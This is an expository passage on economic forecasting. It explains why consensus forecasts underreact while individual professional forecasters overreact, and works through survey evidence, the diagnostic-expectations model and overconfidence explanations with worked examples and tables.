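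This account fits evidence from the Good Judgment Project, which has recruited thousands of people since 2011 to forecast international politics. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that extremizing generally improved the project's averages, but that the averages for teams of its best performers, the "superforecasters," often needed little or none. The superforecasters were well informed and worked together, so each forecast already contained most of what the team knew. For 123 questions put to 44 superforecasters, a method that uses the forecasts to estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps lowered the average squared error from 0.132 to 0.123.

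Sometimes the average is already too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the published version of the work by Lichtendahl and colleagues, reports that their method moved the average back toward the base rate in 18 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the data. This doesn't contradict Satopää and Ungar's theorem, which holds over many questions and assumes reliable forecasters. An average can still be too extreme on a particular question, and when individuals overreact, their average needs a smaller multiplier.

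The forecasts alone may not reveal the right multiplier. Two people who both say 2/3 may have seen the same coin flip or different ones. Analysts usually pick the multiplier that would have worked best on past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on an online forum, warns that this adds another number for the analyst to choose. A multiplier fitted to one crowd may also be wrong for another whose members share more of their information, for example because they can read each other's forecasts.

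## What panels of professional forecasters show

In a panel of Bayesian forecasters with private information, the consensus slope would be positive and the individual slopes would be zero. Bordalo and colleagues estimated both for 22 series of forecasts, covering 18 US variables. The consensus underreacts in most series and individuals overreact in most, but only nine of the 22, including nominal GDP, combine a positive consensus slope with a negative individual one.

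### The data and the regressions

Fifteen of the series come from the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* and cover output, prices, spending, housing starts, unemployment and three interest rates. The other seven come from Blue Chip and cover real GDP and six interest rates. Four variables appear in both surveys. The oldest series begin in 1968, most of the interest-rate series begin in the 1980s or 1990s, and all 22 series end in 2016.

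Every forecast is for about a year ahead. For variables such as GDP and prices, the forecast is of growth from the quarter before the survey to the third quarter after it. For unemployment and interest rates, it is of the average level in the third quarter after the survey. Bordalo and colleagues measure the outcome with the first figure that statistical agencies publish.

There are two ways to run the regression for individuals. One is the pooled regression, which fits a single line to all the panelists' errors and revisions. This gives thousands of data points, but they contain less information than the same number of independent observations, because a single recession can surprise forty forecasters at once. The standard errors therefore have to allow for correlated errors across forecasters.

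Pooling forecasters can also hide overreaction. Suppose an optimist always starts one point too high, a pessimist always starts one point too low, and both correct half of that error as data come in. The optimist revises down but is still too high, and the pessimist revises up but is still too low. Their revisions and remaining errors (outcome minus forecast) therefore have the same sign, which looks like underreaction even if both respond correctly to all other news.

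The alternative is to fit a separate line for each panelist and take the median slope. A panelist's constant optimism then goes into her own intercept. But few panelists stay for long, so each slope is imprecise. Bordalo and colleagues leave out anyone with fewer than ten observations.

### The results

The consensus slope is positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5 percent level in nine. The pooled individual slope is negative in 14, and significantly so in eight. By chance, only about one series in forty should have a significantly negative slope, so eight out of 22 is far too many to be luck. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this count suggests, because three of the eight series are corporate bond yields, which tend to move together.

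Separate regressions for each panelist give similar results. The median slope is negative in 17 series. For most variables, 20 to 30 percent of panelists have a significantly negative slope, and only about 5 percent have a significantly positive one.

These seven series from the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* show how much the results vary, with standard errors in brackets:

| Series | Consensus slope | Pooled individual slope | Median panelist's slope |
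|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) | −0.20 |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 (0.34) | −0.43 (0.04) | −0.44 |
| GDP-deflator inflation | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) | −0.11 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) | 0.23 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.28 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 (0.27) | −0.19 (0.10) | −0.24 |
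| Federal government consumption | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) | −0.52 |

The GDP deflator is a price index for everything counted in GDP, and government consumption is roughly what governments spend on goods and services.

Of the 22 series, only nominal GDP has both a significantly positive consensus slope and a significantly negative pooled individual slope at the 5 percent level. At the 10 percent level, three more qualify: state and local government consumption, industrial production, and real GDP in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. So the evidence that individuals overreact while the consensus underreacts comes mostly from the pattern across many variables.

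The consensus slope is higher than the pooled individual slope in all 22 series, including the eight where both slopes are positive and the five where both are negative. Information scattered among forecasters should produce this gap whether individuals overreact or underreact.

### The exceptions

Individuals clearly underreact in their forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. When panelists raised their unemployment forecasts by one point, they should on average have raised them by about 1.3 points. The pooled slope is also significantly positive for the three-month Treasury rate in both surveys and for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate the US central bank targets. Because these three interest-rate series move so closely together, they amount to one exception to individual overreaction.

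Neither scattered information nor overreaction can explain this, and Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for it. The long decline in interest rates, which forecasters were slow to recognize, probably doesn't explain it either. The average forecast was too high by similar amounts for the three-month rate (0.54 points) and the ten-year rate (0.49 points), yet individuals seem to overreact when forecasting the ten-year rate.

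Inflation only partly fits the pattern. Of all 22 series, the GDP deflator has the consensus forecast that underreacts most, but its pooled individual slope is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero, the value expected for Bayesian forecasters. The median panelist's slope is slightly negative.

Federal government consumption is the only series in which the consensus seems to overreact strongly, though the slope is just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Individuals also overreact more in this series than in any other. On average, their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had taken back almost three-fifths of each revision.

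The revisions don't support the idea that forecasters all overreact to the same budget news. In 88 percent of quarters, fewer than four in five panelists revised their federal forecasts in the same direction. They disagreed about as often over state and local government consumption. Individuals overreact strongly there too, but the consensus underreacts, and these figures don't explain why it differs from the federal consensus.

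### How often forecasters revise

Few panelists leave their forecasts unchanged for a whole quarter. The share who do is close to zero for housing starts, 5 percent for the GDP deflator, 18 percent for unemployment and 23 percent for the federal funds rate, the highest in the data. These figures may be too high, because forecasters often round rates to one decimal place, which hides small changes.

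Panelists also often disagree about which way to revise. In 54 to 90 percent of quarters, depending on the series, fewer than 80 percent of them revise in the same direction. The figure is lowest for the ten-year Treasury rate in the Blue Chip survey, which makes sense because every forecaster can watch the bond market.

Panelists all have the latest official statistics in front of them, so a lack of access to these doesn't explain why they disagree. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) notes that the survey form prints the latest figure for each variable next to the space for the forecast. But a figure of 3 percent may lead someone who expected 2 to revise up and someone who expected 4 to revise down. Opposite revisions therefore don't prove that panelists received different information this quarter. They may reflect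 different expectations from last quarter, which must have come from different information or models at some earlier point.

Monthly data show more inertia. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) follows about 100 forecasters a year who posted US inflation forecasts on Bloomberg terminals between 2010 and 2019. In an average month, 43 percent changed their forecast for the current calendar year, or about five changes a year per forecaster. If every forecaster were equally likely to revise, about 19 percent would leave a forecast unchanged for three months, compared with 7 percent for consumer price inflation in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. One reason may be that panelists fill in a new form for each quarterly survey, while a forecast on Bloomberg stays up until its author changes it.

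Forecasters on Bloomberg are less likely to revise a forecast the older it is, even though the oldest forecasts most need revising. The chance that a forecaster changes a forecast in a given month is about 50 percent if it is new, less than 30 percent if it is six months old and about 10 percent if it is eleven months old. These forecasters still overreact by the usual test. After allowing for how far each forecast was from the consensus, Baley and Turen found a negative individual slope at every horizon from one to twelve months, with an average of −0.76.

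### Other panels

Adam and colleagues repeated the test on the same survey, running both regressions for forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead, and mostly confirmed the original results. The consensus slope was positive for almost every variable and horizon. Individual slopes were often significantly negative. Only unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate had significantly positive individual slopes, so these exceptions don't depend on using a one-year horizon.

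The awkward result for inflation changes in later work. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024), Broer and Kohlhas used data up to early 2020 and gave each forecaster a separate intercept, which removes the effect of consistent optimism or pessimism. For the GDP deflator, they found a consensus slope of 1.12 and an individual slope of −0.20, both clearly different from zero. The separate intercepts probably explain part of the change in the individual slope from the earlier 0.18, but the forecast horizon and the years also differ slightly.

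They then looked at two other panels, the Livingston Survey and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers the euro area. *Biases in Survey Inflation Expectations* (Chen, Górnicka and Zdarek, 2022) studies a fourth panel, the Consensus Economics forecasts of current-year inflation in ten euro-area countries up to mid-2019.

| Panel and variable | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
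|---|---|---|
| US *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, GDP-deflator inflation | 1.12 (0.29) | −0.20 (0.07) |
| US *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, real GDP | 0.78 (0.26) | −0.19 (0.06) |
| Livingston Survey, consumer price inflation | 1.18 (0.74) | −0.27 (0.08) |
| Livingston Survey, real GDP | 0.27 (0.20) | −0.33 (0.13) |
| European Central Bank survey, inflation | 0.50 (0.44) | −0.17 (0.18) |
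| European Central Bank survey, real GDP | 0.62 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.17) |
| Consensus Economics, inflation, one-month revisions | 1.19 (0.13) | −0.28 (0.01) |
| Consensus Economics, inflation, three-month revisions | 0.56 (0.07) | −0.10 (0.01) |

The only exception to the pattern is euro-area GDP, for which individual forecasters underreact. Broer and Kohlhas put little weight on this result because that survey's data begin only in 2000, and a few large recessions could easily dominate such a short period.

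Banks and investment firms supply many of the panelists, but forecasters at other firms overreact too. In the US survey, Broer and Kohlhas found individual slopes for the GDP deflator of −0.377 among financial firms and −0.379 among other firms.

The degree of overreaction also changes over time. In the euro area, Chen and colleagues found that individuals overreacted more after the global financial crisis than before it, while the average forecast responded less to economic shocks. They also found that underreaction in the average forecast can give way to overreaction. One to two years after an oil supply shock, professionals' average forecast overestimated the effect on inflation.

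Policymakers seem to differ from professional forecasters. In *Behavioral underpinnings of overreaction in inflation expectations across economic agents*, Cornand, Hubert and Portier (2025) compared US inflation forecasts from several groups. Members of the committee that sets US interest rates overreacted strongly as individuals, but their combined forecast showed no underreaction. They probably share most of their information because they meet regularly to discuss the economy, which could explain the result.

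Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts of a year or less, and consensus underreaction may not extend much further. In *Overreaction and forecast horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) found that average forecasts from 89 countries underreacted at horizons of up to one year but overreacted at two years or more.

Bonaglia, d'Arienzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Volatility of Inflation Expectations and Interest Rates*, found something similar for inflation in 18 advanced economies. They regressed consensus errors on the revision over the past year and on the forecast from a year earlier. The coefficient on the revision was an insignificant 0.16 for the current year and a significant −1.30 for inflation five years ahead. When they used only the revision, as in the standard test, the long-horizon slopes were still negative but no longer significant.

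### The inflation surge after 2020

In 2021, inflation rose faster than almost anyone expected. In *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, Gourio and Sarma compared the inflation forecasts of US households, professional forecasters and central bank policymakers. All three groups made errors between 2020 and 2024 that were, on average, about three times as large as before the pandemic.

How forecasts changed as news came in is better evidence of underreaction than the size of the errors, because the shocks were also unusually large. In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) studied the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for a large group of countries from early 2021 to late 2022 and found that the Fund revised them too slowly. The Fund publishes a single forecast for each country, so the slow revisions aren't simply a result of averaging a panel.

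The studies above that compare individual and consensus slopes all use data that end by 2020, so they provide little evidence on whether individual panelists overreacted during the inflation surge. If most panelists raised their forecasts and inflation still came in higher than they predicted, adding those years would raise both inflation slopes, making consensus underreaction look stronger and individual overreaction look weaker.

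## Diagnostic expectations and how both findings can hold at once

Scattered information explains why a consensus underreacts, but if forecasters were Bayesian, the individual slopes would be zero. To explain the negative slopes as well, Bordalo and colleagues keep the private signals but drop the assumption that forecasters are Bayesian. Their model, diagnostic expectations, builds on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research into how people judge probabilities.

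### Representativeness

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people often overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is representative of that group, meaning much more common there than elsewhere. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) gives the example of hair color in Ireland. Only one Irish person in ten has red hair, but that is ten times the share worldwide, so people overestimate how many Irish people have it.

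| Hair color | Share of the Irish | Share of the world | Ratio | Judged share of the Irish if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 23% |
| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Dark brown | 50% | 85% | 0.6 | 28% |

To get the last column, the model multiplies each true share by its ratio raised to the power θ (theta), then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. θ measures how strongly representativeness distorts a person's judgment. When θ is zero, the judged shares equal the true ones. When θ is 0.5, the judged share of red hair more than doubles, and dark brown falls from the most common color to the second most common.

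In their 2022 overview, Bordalo and colleagues attribute this mistake to memory. When people think of the Irish, red-haired people come to mind quickly because red hair is so rare elsewhere. Dark-haired Irish people are harder to recall because they resemble other dark-haired Europeans.

News can distort judgment in the same way. Sick people are far more common among patients who test positive for a disease than among those who test negative. Doctors therefore tend to overestimate the chance that a patient with a positive test is sick, even when the disease is so rare that most positive results are false.

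### How news distorts a forecast

The economist in the earlier example expects growth of 4 percent and receives a signal of 6, with a gain of one half. A Bayesian would move the center of the bell curve for growth from 4 to 5, making growth of 7 percent more likely than before and growth of 2 percent less likely. In the model, the economist gives too much weight to outcomes like 7 percent because the news has brought them to mind.

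The model compares two sets of Bayesian beliefs about the outcome x. One is f(x | news), the beliefs that the actual signal justifies. The other is f(x | no news), the beliefs that a signal of exactly 4 would have justified. The representativeness of an outcome is the ratio

R(x) = f(x | news) / f(x | no news)

and the economist's distorted beliefs are

f^θ(x) = f(x | news) × R(x)^θ / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is the rule from the hair-color table, with "news" in place of the Irish and "no news" in place of the world.

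With bell curves, the rule becomes very simple. Let m₀ be the center of the curve without news, m the center with news, and V their variance. The variance is the same for both, since a signal that matches the forecast reduces uncertainty just as much as one that doesn't. R(x) is then proportional to exp[x(m − m₀)/V]. Multiplying a bell curve by this expression raised to the power θ moves its center by θ(m − m₀) and leaves its width unchanged. The new forecast is therefore m + θ(m − m₀). Since the Bayesian revision, m − m₀, is G times the surprise,

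new forecast = m₀ + (1 + θ) × G × (signal − m₀)

This is the Bayesian rule with the gain multiplied by 1 + θ. If θ is 0.5, the economist reacts 50 percent too much and forecasts 5.5 instead of 5.

Bordalo and colleagues say that such beliefs have a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a change that the news justifies. Without news there is no distortion. The forecasts are too volatile, but they are not biased on average because good and bad surprises balance out over time.

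The overreaction is also temporary. The m₀ in the formula is what a Bayesian would have forecast before the signal, not the exaggerated number the economist may have published last quarter. By next quarter, today's signal is no longer news, and the exaggeration disappears. An overly optimistic forecast therefore comes down even if no bad news arrives. How long news stays "new" is a modelling choice. The study of macroeconomic forecasts uses one quarter, whereas in earlier work on analysts' forecasts for US companies, a comparison with the previous three years fitted best.

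### The individual slope

Let r be the revision that a Bayesian would make this quarter, and r₋₁ the one a Bayesian would have made last quarter. The overreacting forecaster's own revision is

(1 + θ)r − θρr₋₁

The first part is her exaggerated response to the latest news. The second part undoes last quarter's exaggeration, scaled by the persistence ρ because only that fraction of the earlier shock remains. Her error is the Bayesian's error minus θr.

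A Bayesian's error and past revisions are uncorrelated with r, which leaves a covariance between her error and revision of −θ(1 + θ) times the variance of r. The variance of her revision is (1 + θ)² + θ²ρ² times the variance of r. Dividing the first by the second gives

individual slope = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]

The slope is zero if θ is zero and negative if θ is positive. With θ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.9, it is about −0.31. The noise in the signals doesn't appear in the formula, so poorly informed and well-informed forecasters with the same θ have the same slope if they forecast the same series.

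### The crowd example with overreaction

The crowd from earlier starts with a forecast of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and its private signals have a noise variance of 2. A Bayesian forecaster moves one third of the way to the signal. With θ at 0.5, every forecaster moves halfway instead.

For a person with signal s, the revision is s/2 and the error is x − s/2. Signals have a variance of 3, so

cov(x − s/2, s/2) = 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4

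The variance of the revision is 3/4, which gives an individual slope of −1/3. This example has no earlier overreaction to undo, so the term with ρ drops out and the slope is −θ/(1 + θ).

Averaging removes the private noise, so the consensus is x/2. Its error is also x/2, and its slope is +1. Both findings therefore hold for the same set of forecasts. If x is 1.5, someone who sees a signal of 3 forecasts 1.5, although the average outcome after such a signal is only 1. But the consensus is 0.75, half the actual outcome.

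Overreaction raises an individual's mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.75 but lowers that of the consensus from 0.44 to 0.25. When everyone overreacts by 50 percent, the effect on the average is the same as extremizing it with a multiplier of 1.5. It would therefore be a mistake to shrink the panel's average toward its old value just because the panelists overreact.

### When the consensus still underreacts

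If all the information is private, the consensus slope is positive as long as

θ < σ²/Σ

where σ² is again the noise variance and Σ the prior variance. This ratio is also the Bayesian consensus slope, (1 − G)/G. Overreaction pushes the consensus slope down, and the condition says that it must not push harder than scattered information pushes up. Put another way, (1 + θ)G must be less than one, so that forecasters still stop short of their own signals.

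In the example, the limit is 2. If θ were 2, each person's forecast would equal their signal. The individual slope would be −2/3, and each person would do worse on average than by always forecasting 0. But the noise in their signals would average out, so the consensus would equal x. If θ were above 2, people's forecasts would be more extreme than their signals, and the consensus would overreact.

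Real forecasters face a changing x, so Σ depends on how fast new shocks add uncertainty and how fast signals remove it. It settles where

Σ = ρ² × Σσ²/(Σ + σ²) + σᵤ²

with σᵤ² as the variance of the shocks. Across their estimation methods, Bordalo and colleagues find that the standard deviation of private noise averages between 1.30 and 1.74 times that of the shocks. With a persistence of 0.9, this puts the limit for θ between about 1.0 and 1.5. A θ of 0.5 is well below that, so the model predicts consensus underreaction for a typical series.

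In one-off examples like the crowd's, overreaction divides "one plus the slope" by 1 + θ, for both individuals and the consensus. With θ = 0.5, one plus the consensus slope falls from 3 to 2, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. The same arithmetic works roughly for nominal GDP. Its individual slope of −0.22 implies a θ of about 0.28, so its consensus slope would have been about 1.0 instead of 0.56 if the forecasters had been Bayesian. The noisy-signal model converts the consensus slope of 0.56 directly into a gain of 0.64, but that figure is (1 + θ)G, where the gain G is only about 0.5. The consensus slope therefore makes the forecasters' information look better than it is, because overreaction offsets part of the consensus's sluggishness.

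### Public signals

Now let half of the precision come from a public signal. As before, the private and public signals each have a noise variance of 4, and a Bayesian gives each a weight of one sixth. Overreaction raises both weights to one quarter. If v is the public noise, the consensus is x/2 + v/4 and its error is x/2 − v/4. Their covariance is

1/4 − 4/16 = 0

so the consensus slope is exactly zero. If all the information is public, everyone makes the same forecast, and the consensus has the individual slope of −1/3.

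| Share of precision that is public | Individual slope, θ = 0.5 | Consensus slope, θ = 0.5 | Consensus slope, Bayesian | Consensus mean squared error, θ = 0.5 | Consensus mean squared error, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Half | −0.33 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The table illustrates Corollary 1 in the study by Bordalo and colleagues, the earlier result about replacing private information with public information. The corollary holds if θ is positive and below the limit for private information, both for one-off forecasts and for a changing x.

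A consensus slope of zero is therefore weak evidence that forecasters are rational. In the third row, every forecaster overreacts by 50 percent, but the consensus slope is zero because this overreaction exactly offsets the forecasters' ignorance of each other's signals. The ten-year Treasury rate may be a real example, since the slope for its consensus forecast is close to zero even though individuals seem to overreact.

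Forecasts of credit spreads suggest that a consensus can overreact when all the forecasters watch the same market. The spread here is the extra interest that medium-grade corporate bonds pay over US government bonds. Bordalo and colleagues compared Blue Chip consensus forecasts from 1999 to 2014 with the average spread over the previous year. When the past spread was one percentage point higher, the spread over the next year was about 0.39 points higher, but the consensus forecast was 0.65 points higher. Forecasters expected calm or troubled markets to last longer than they did. The sample has only 64 quarters, including one huge financial crisis. A different test, the error-on-revision regression, finds no significant overreaction in the consensus forecast of the yield on these bonds.

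Shared news could also explain the consensus slope of about −0.5 after September 11, 2001. If all the relevant news was public, the slope in the model is −θ/(1 + θ), so a slope of −0.5 requires a θ of 1. That value is high but not absurd, and one episode isn't enough to estimate θ precisely.

Private news can have a similar effect if it keeps pushing forecasts in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that when information spreads slowly, individual overreactions may build up until the consensus overshoots. They report proving this for a version of the model with sticky information, but leave looking for this delayed overreaction in the data to later work.

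### How large is θ?

Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ for their 22 series in three ways. They then simulated forecasts with these estimates and compared the resulting slopes with the real ones.

| What the estimate has to match | θ | Correlation with real individual slopes | Correlation with real consensus slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of errors and revisions, separately for each series | 0.59 on average | 0.76 | 0.18 |
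| Individual slope and variance of revisions, separately for each series | 0.42 on average | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| The same, but with one θ for all series | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The first method is the most independent check, because it doesn't use the slopes. Widely differing forecasts suggest noisy private signals, and Bayesians with noisy signals would revise cautiously. If forecasts differ widely and the consensus still moves a lot, θ must be positive. The estimates of θ range from 0.3 to about 1.5. However, this method allows only values of zero or more, so it could not have found underreaction. It also predicts the consensus slopes poorly, with a correlation of 0.18 that is indistinguishable from zero. Bordalo and colleagues suspect that imprecise estimates of the noise are part of the reason.

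The second method works backward from each individual slope to the θ that would produce it. The high correlation with individual slopes is therefore almost automatic, and the 0.65 correlation with consensus slopes is more interesting. The average θ of 0.42 depends heavily on federal government consumption, and without that series it is about 0.15. The estimate for that series is 5.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.38 to 27.85. Its slope of −0.59 is close to the most negative value the formula allows for the series, so very small changes in the slope produce very large changes in θ.

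The common value of 0.5 is also less certain than it looks. At that value, the formula implies individual slopes of about −0.3, but the pooled slopes in the data average about −0.09. Bordalo and colleagues fit simulated slopes to the data instead of using the formula. Their simulations use each series' actual history over the quarters in which each panelist took part, and slopes from such short histories can differ substantially from the formula's long-run value.

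Other data suggest stronger overreaction. Earlier studies by overlapping groups of researchers put θ at 0.9 for both credit spreads and analysts' forecasts of company earnings growth. Bordalo and colleagues accordingly say in their 2022 overview that people react about twice as much as they should. That is too high for professional forecasts of the economy, where the evidence supports a positive θ for most series. A value of 0.5 is a convenient round figure for examples, but it does not fit every forecast.

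### Persistence and the differences between series

The formula for the individual slope predicts less overreaction in more persistent series. When shocks last longer, a larger share of each revision reverses last quarter's exaggeration. That share doesn't predict the new error, so it moves the slope closer to zero.

To test this, Bordalo and colleagues estimated the persistence of each series and compared it with the individual slopes. Persistence has a statistically significant correlation of 0.49 with the pooled slopes. Its correlation with the median panelist's slope is 0.37, not quite significant at the 5 percent level. Government consumption and housing starts, for example, are less persistent and show clear overreaction, while short-term interest rates are very persistent and show none.

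The formula correctly implies that slopes rise with persistence, but the implied change is much too small. Persistence in these series ranges from about 0.8 to almost 1. With θ at 0.5, the formula's slope changes only from −0.31 to −0.30 over this range, while the actual slopes range from −0.59 to 0.34. Part of the correlation also comes from unemployment and short-term interest rates, which have positive slopes that the formula rules out for any positive θ. Much of the pattern may therefore come from something else that varies with persistence.

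There is better evidence that forecasters take some account of persistence. When panelists revise their two-quarter-ahead forecast, they also revise their three-quarter-ahead forecast, and the two revisions are more closely related in more persistent series. This fits the "kernel of truth," since forecasters seem to know roughly how long shocks last even if they exaggerate the latest one. It doesn't fit adaptive expectations, an older model in which people extrapolate from past values using fixed weights.

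With one θ for every series, the model accounts for 33 percent of the variation in individual slopes and 32 percent in consensus slopes. These percentages are squared correlations, so they measure how well the model ranks the series, not how accurately it predicts the size of the slopes. Letting θ differ by series raises the share for consensus slopes to 42 percent. For individual slopes, it raises the share to 57 percent with the first method and 85 percent with the second, though the second uses those slopes as an input.

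The model doesn't explain why θ should differ. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that forecasters may put more effort into headline figures such as GDP, inflation and unemployment, and rely more on intuition for the rest. They also find that forecasters who overreact more in one series tend to do so in others, which suggests that θ partly reflects a personal tendency. But some of the variation in θ may make up for things the model leaves out, such as public signals.

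### What the model cannot explain

Under diagnostic expectations, consensus forecasts can underreact or overreact, but individual forecasters can only overreact. The model therefore fails mainly on unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals clearly underreact. Matching the slopes for these variables requires a negative θ, between about −0.17 and −0.28. The formulas still work with a negative θ, but the psychological explanation doesn't, because people would have to neglect the outcomes that the news has made more likely.

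In these series, the test may register overreaction as underreaction. In the basic model, the effect of a shock simply fades, but many economic series keep moving in the same direction at first and later partly reverse. People who overreact should exaggerate both the momentum and the reversal. After news that raises the near-term outlook, a forecaster who expects too much of a reversal will predict too low a value for later quarters, which looks like underreaction.

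Bordalo and colleagues tested this by predicting the error of the three-quarter-ahead forecast separately from the revisions to the one-quarter-ahead and two-quarter-ahead forecasts. For most series with such reversals, the signs were as predicted, and even unemployment and short-term rates now showed some overreaction. However, when they allowed for reversals and estimated θ again from the variances, it was practically zero for unemployment and the federal funds rate, which removes the evidence of underreaction but gives little support for overreaction.

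The same problem appears outside these surveys. A 2019 study by Bouchaud and others found that individual analysts underreact when they forecast the earnings of US companies a year ahead. But analysts overreact when they forecast earnings growth over several years. Forecasts of short-term and long-term interest rates show a similar split. Bordalo and colleagues think an extension of their model may explain part of this contrast. They acknowledge, however, that they have no unified account of individual under- and overreaction and may need to add a separate force to explain underreaction.

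## Other explanations of individual overreaction

In the diagnostic model, people exaggerate all news by the same factor, whatever its source. Other explanations predict overreaction only to private information, or overreaction to some public signals and underreaction to others. Most of them can produce a negative individual slope and a positive consensus slope, so these two slopes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Measuring responses to private and public news separately helps, as does tracking how forecasters' errors develop in the quarters after a shock.

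### Overconfidence in private information

An overconfident forecaster believes that her private signals are more precise than they are, and applies Bayes' rule using that overstated precision. In the crowd example, someone who thinks the noise variance is 1 when it is 2 moves halfway to the signal, as a diagnostic forecaster with θ at 0.5 does. When all the information is private, the two explanations can predict identical forecasts.

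They differ once some of the information is public. Suppose again that each forecaster sees a private and a public signal, each with a noise variance of 4. An overconfident forecaster who thinks the variance of her private noise is only 2 gives that signal too much weight, which leaves less weight for the public signal:

| Forecaster | Weight on private signal | Weight on public signal | Individual slope | Consensus slope |
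|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.62 |

So overconfidence can explain both individual overreaction and consensus underreaction even when half of the precision is public, whereas diagnostic expectations with this θ can't. The consensus slope is even higher with overconfident forecasters than with Bayesian ones, because less of the movement in the consensus comes from public noise.

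Survey data provide direct evidence that forecasters are too sure of themselves. Panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also give probabilities for different ranges of inflation. Broer and Kohlhas report that 95 percent intervals based on these probabilities contain the outcome only 72 to 85 percent of the time, depending on how the intervals are calculated. This doesn't show that the excess confidence comes from private information, because panelists could equally be too sure of a public statistic or of their model of the economy.

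### Separating public news from the rest of a revision

Adam and colleagues measured the public news that each panelist receives. The survey form shows the latest official figures, which each panelist had forecast one quarter earlier, so the difference between a figure and her forecast is news to her. They calculated this difference for 14 variables and used these differences to divide each revision into a part explained by public news, a part explained by the panelist's previous forecast, and a remainder. The remainder should mostly reflect private information, since a few common factors usually drive most of the movement in economic statistics and 14 releases should capture them.

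If forecasters were rational, none of the three parts would predict their errors. But panelists overreacted to the remainder for almost every variable and horizon, underreacted to public news in most cases, and stayed too close to their own previous forecasts for every variable and horizon. Overconfidence in private information predicts all three patterns. Overconfident forecasters stay too close to their old forecasts because they overestimate the quality of the private signals behind them.

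Adam and colleagues then split the remainder into its average across the panel and each person's deviation from that average. Panelists should have reacted less to their own deviation and generally more to the average. Recalculating the forecasts with the average in place of each person's remainder substantially reduced squared errors for nearly every variable. This is consistent with the deviations being mainly noise and the average containing useful information scattered across the panel.

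The model matches these results only if panelists underestimate the standard deviation of their private noise by a factor of two to five. That is a lot of overconfidence, and the true figure may be smaller, since the fitted model consistently predicts more negative individual slopes than those observed. The remainder would also include any random errors in the reported forecasts, which look like overreaction.

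### Why responses to public signals differ

Broer and Kohlhas tested whether public signals predict individual errors in US inflation forecasts. For each percentage point that last quarter's consensus was higher, inflation turned out 0.19 points lower relative to the individual's new forecast (standard error 0.085), which indicates overreaction to the consensus. Forecasters also overreacted to the latest inflation figure. But they underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and the unemployment rate, and to households' inflation expectations in one of two consumer surveys. If none of the signals predicted errors, the probability of finding a set of coefficients like this would be less than one in a thousand.

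In this test, diagnostic expectations imply overreaction to every signal. Simple overconfidence implies a coefficient of zero, even though overconfident forecasters give the public signal too little weight. When the public signal is high, x and the private signals tend to be high too, so the extra weight on the private signals offsets the missing weight on the public one.

To explain the mixed results, Broer and Kohlhas assume that forecasters also think their information is better than other people's. Forecasters therefore regard last quarter's consensus as an unreliable guide and give it too little weight. But the same belief also leads them to expect the consensus to move very little when the economy changes, so they read too much into any movement. Suppose the consensus rises by 0.3 points for each point that x rises, but a forecaster thinks it rises by only 0.1. When she sees an increase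 of 0.3, she infers that x has risen by three points instead of one.

According to the model, forecasters should overreact to precise public signals and underreact to noisy ones. The inflation data fit this prediction, since overreaction is stronger for signals that predict inflation more accurately. There is also some evidence for the assumption itself from a survey of company managers in New Zealand, whose answers imply that they consider their own inflation expectations about 45 percent more accurate than other people's. Professional forecasters may differ from managers in this respect, though.

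In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) argue that Broer and Kohlhas used the wrong measure of public news, because whether a consensus figure is good or bad news depends on the panelist's previous forecast. Gemmi and Valchev instead used the gap between last quarter's consensus and the panelist's own previous forecast, and included her forecast revision in the same regression. The coefficient on the gap was between 0.44 and 0.93 for all 15 series they studied. They interpret these positive coefficients as underreaction to public information.

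The two tests measure different things, so both results could be right. The second test measures whether forecasters give the public signal too little weight compared with their private signals. The diagnostic forecaster in the table above would have a coefficient of zero on the gap because she exaggerates both signals equally. The overconfident forecaster's coefficient would be positive, but only about 0.08. The estimates from real forecasts are much larger, which may be partly because random noise in the reported forecasts also makes the coefficient positive.

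### Standing out from the crowd

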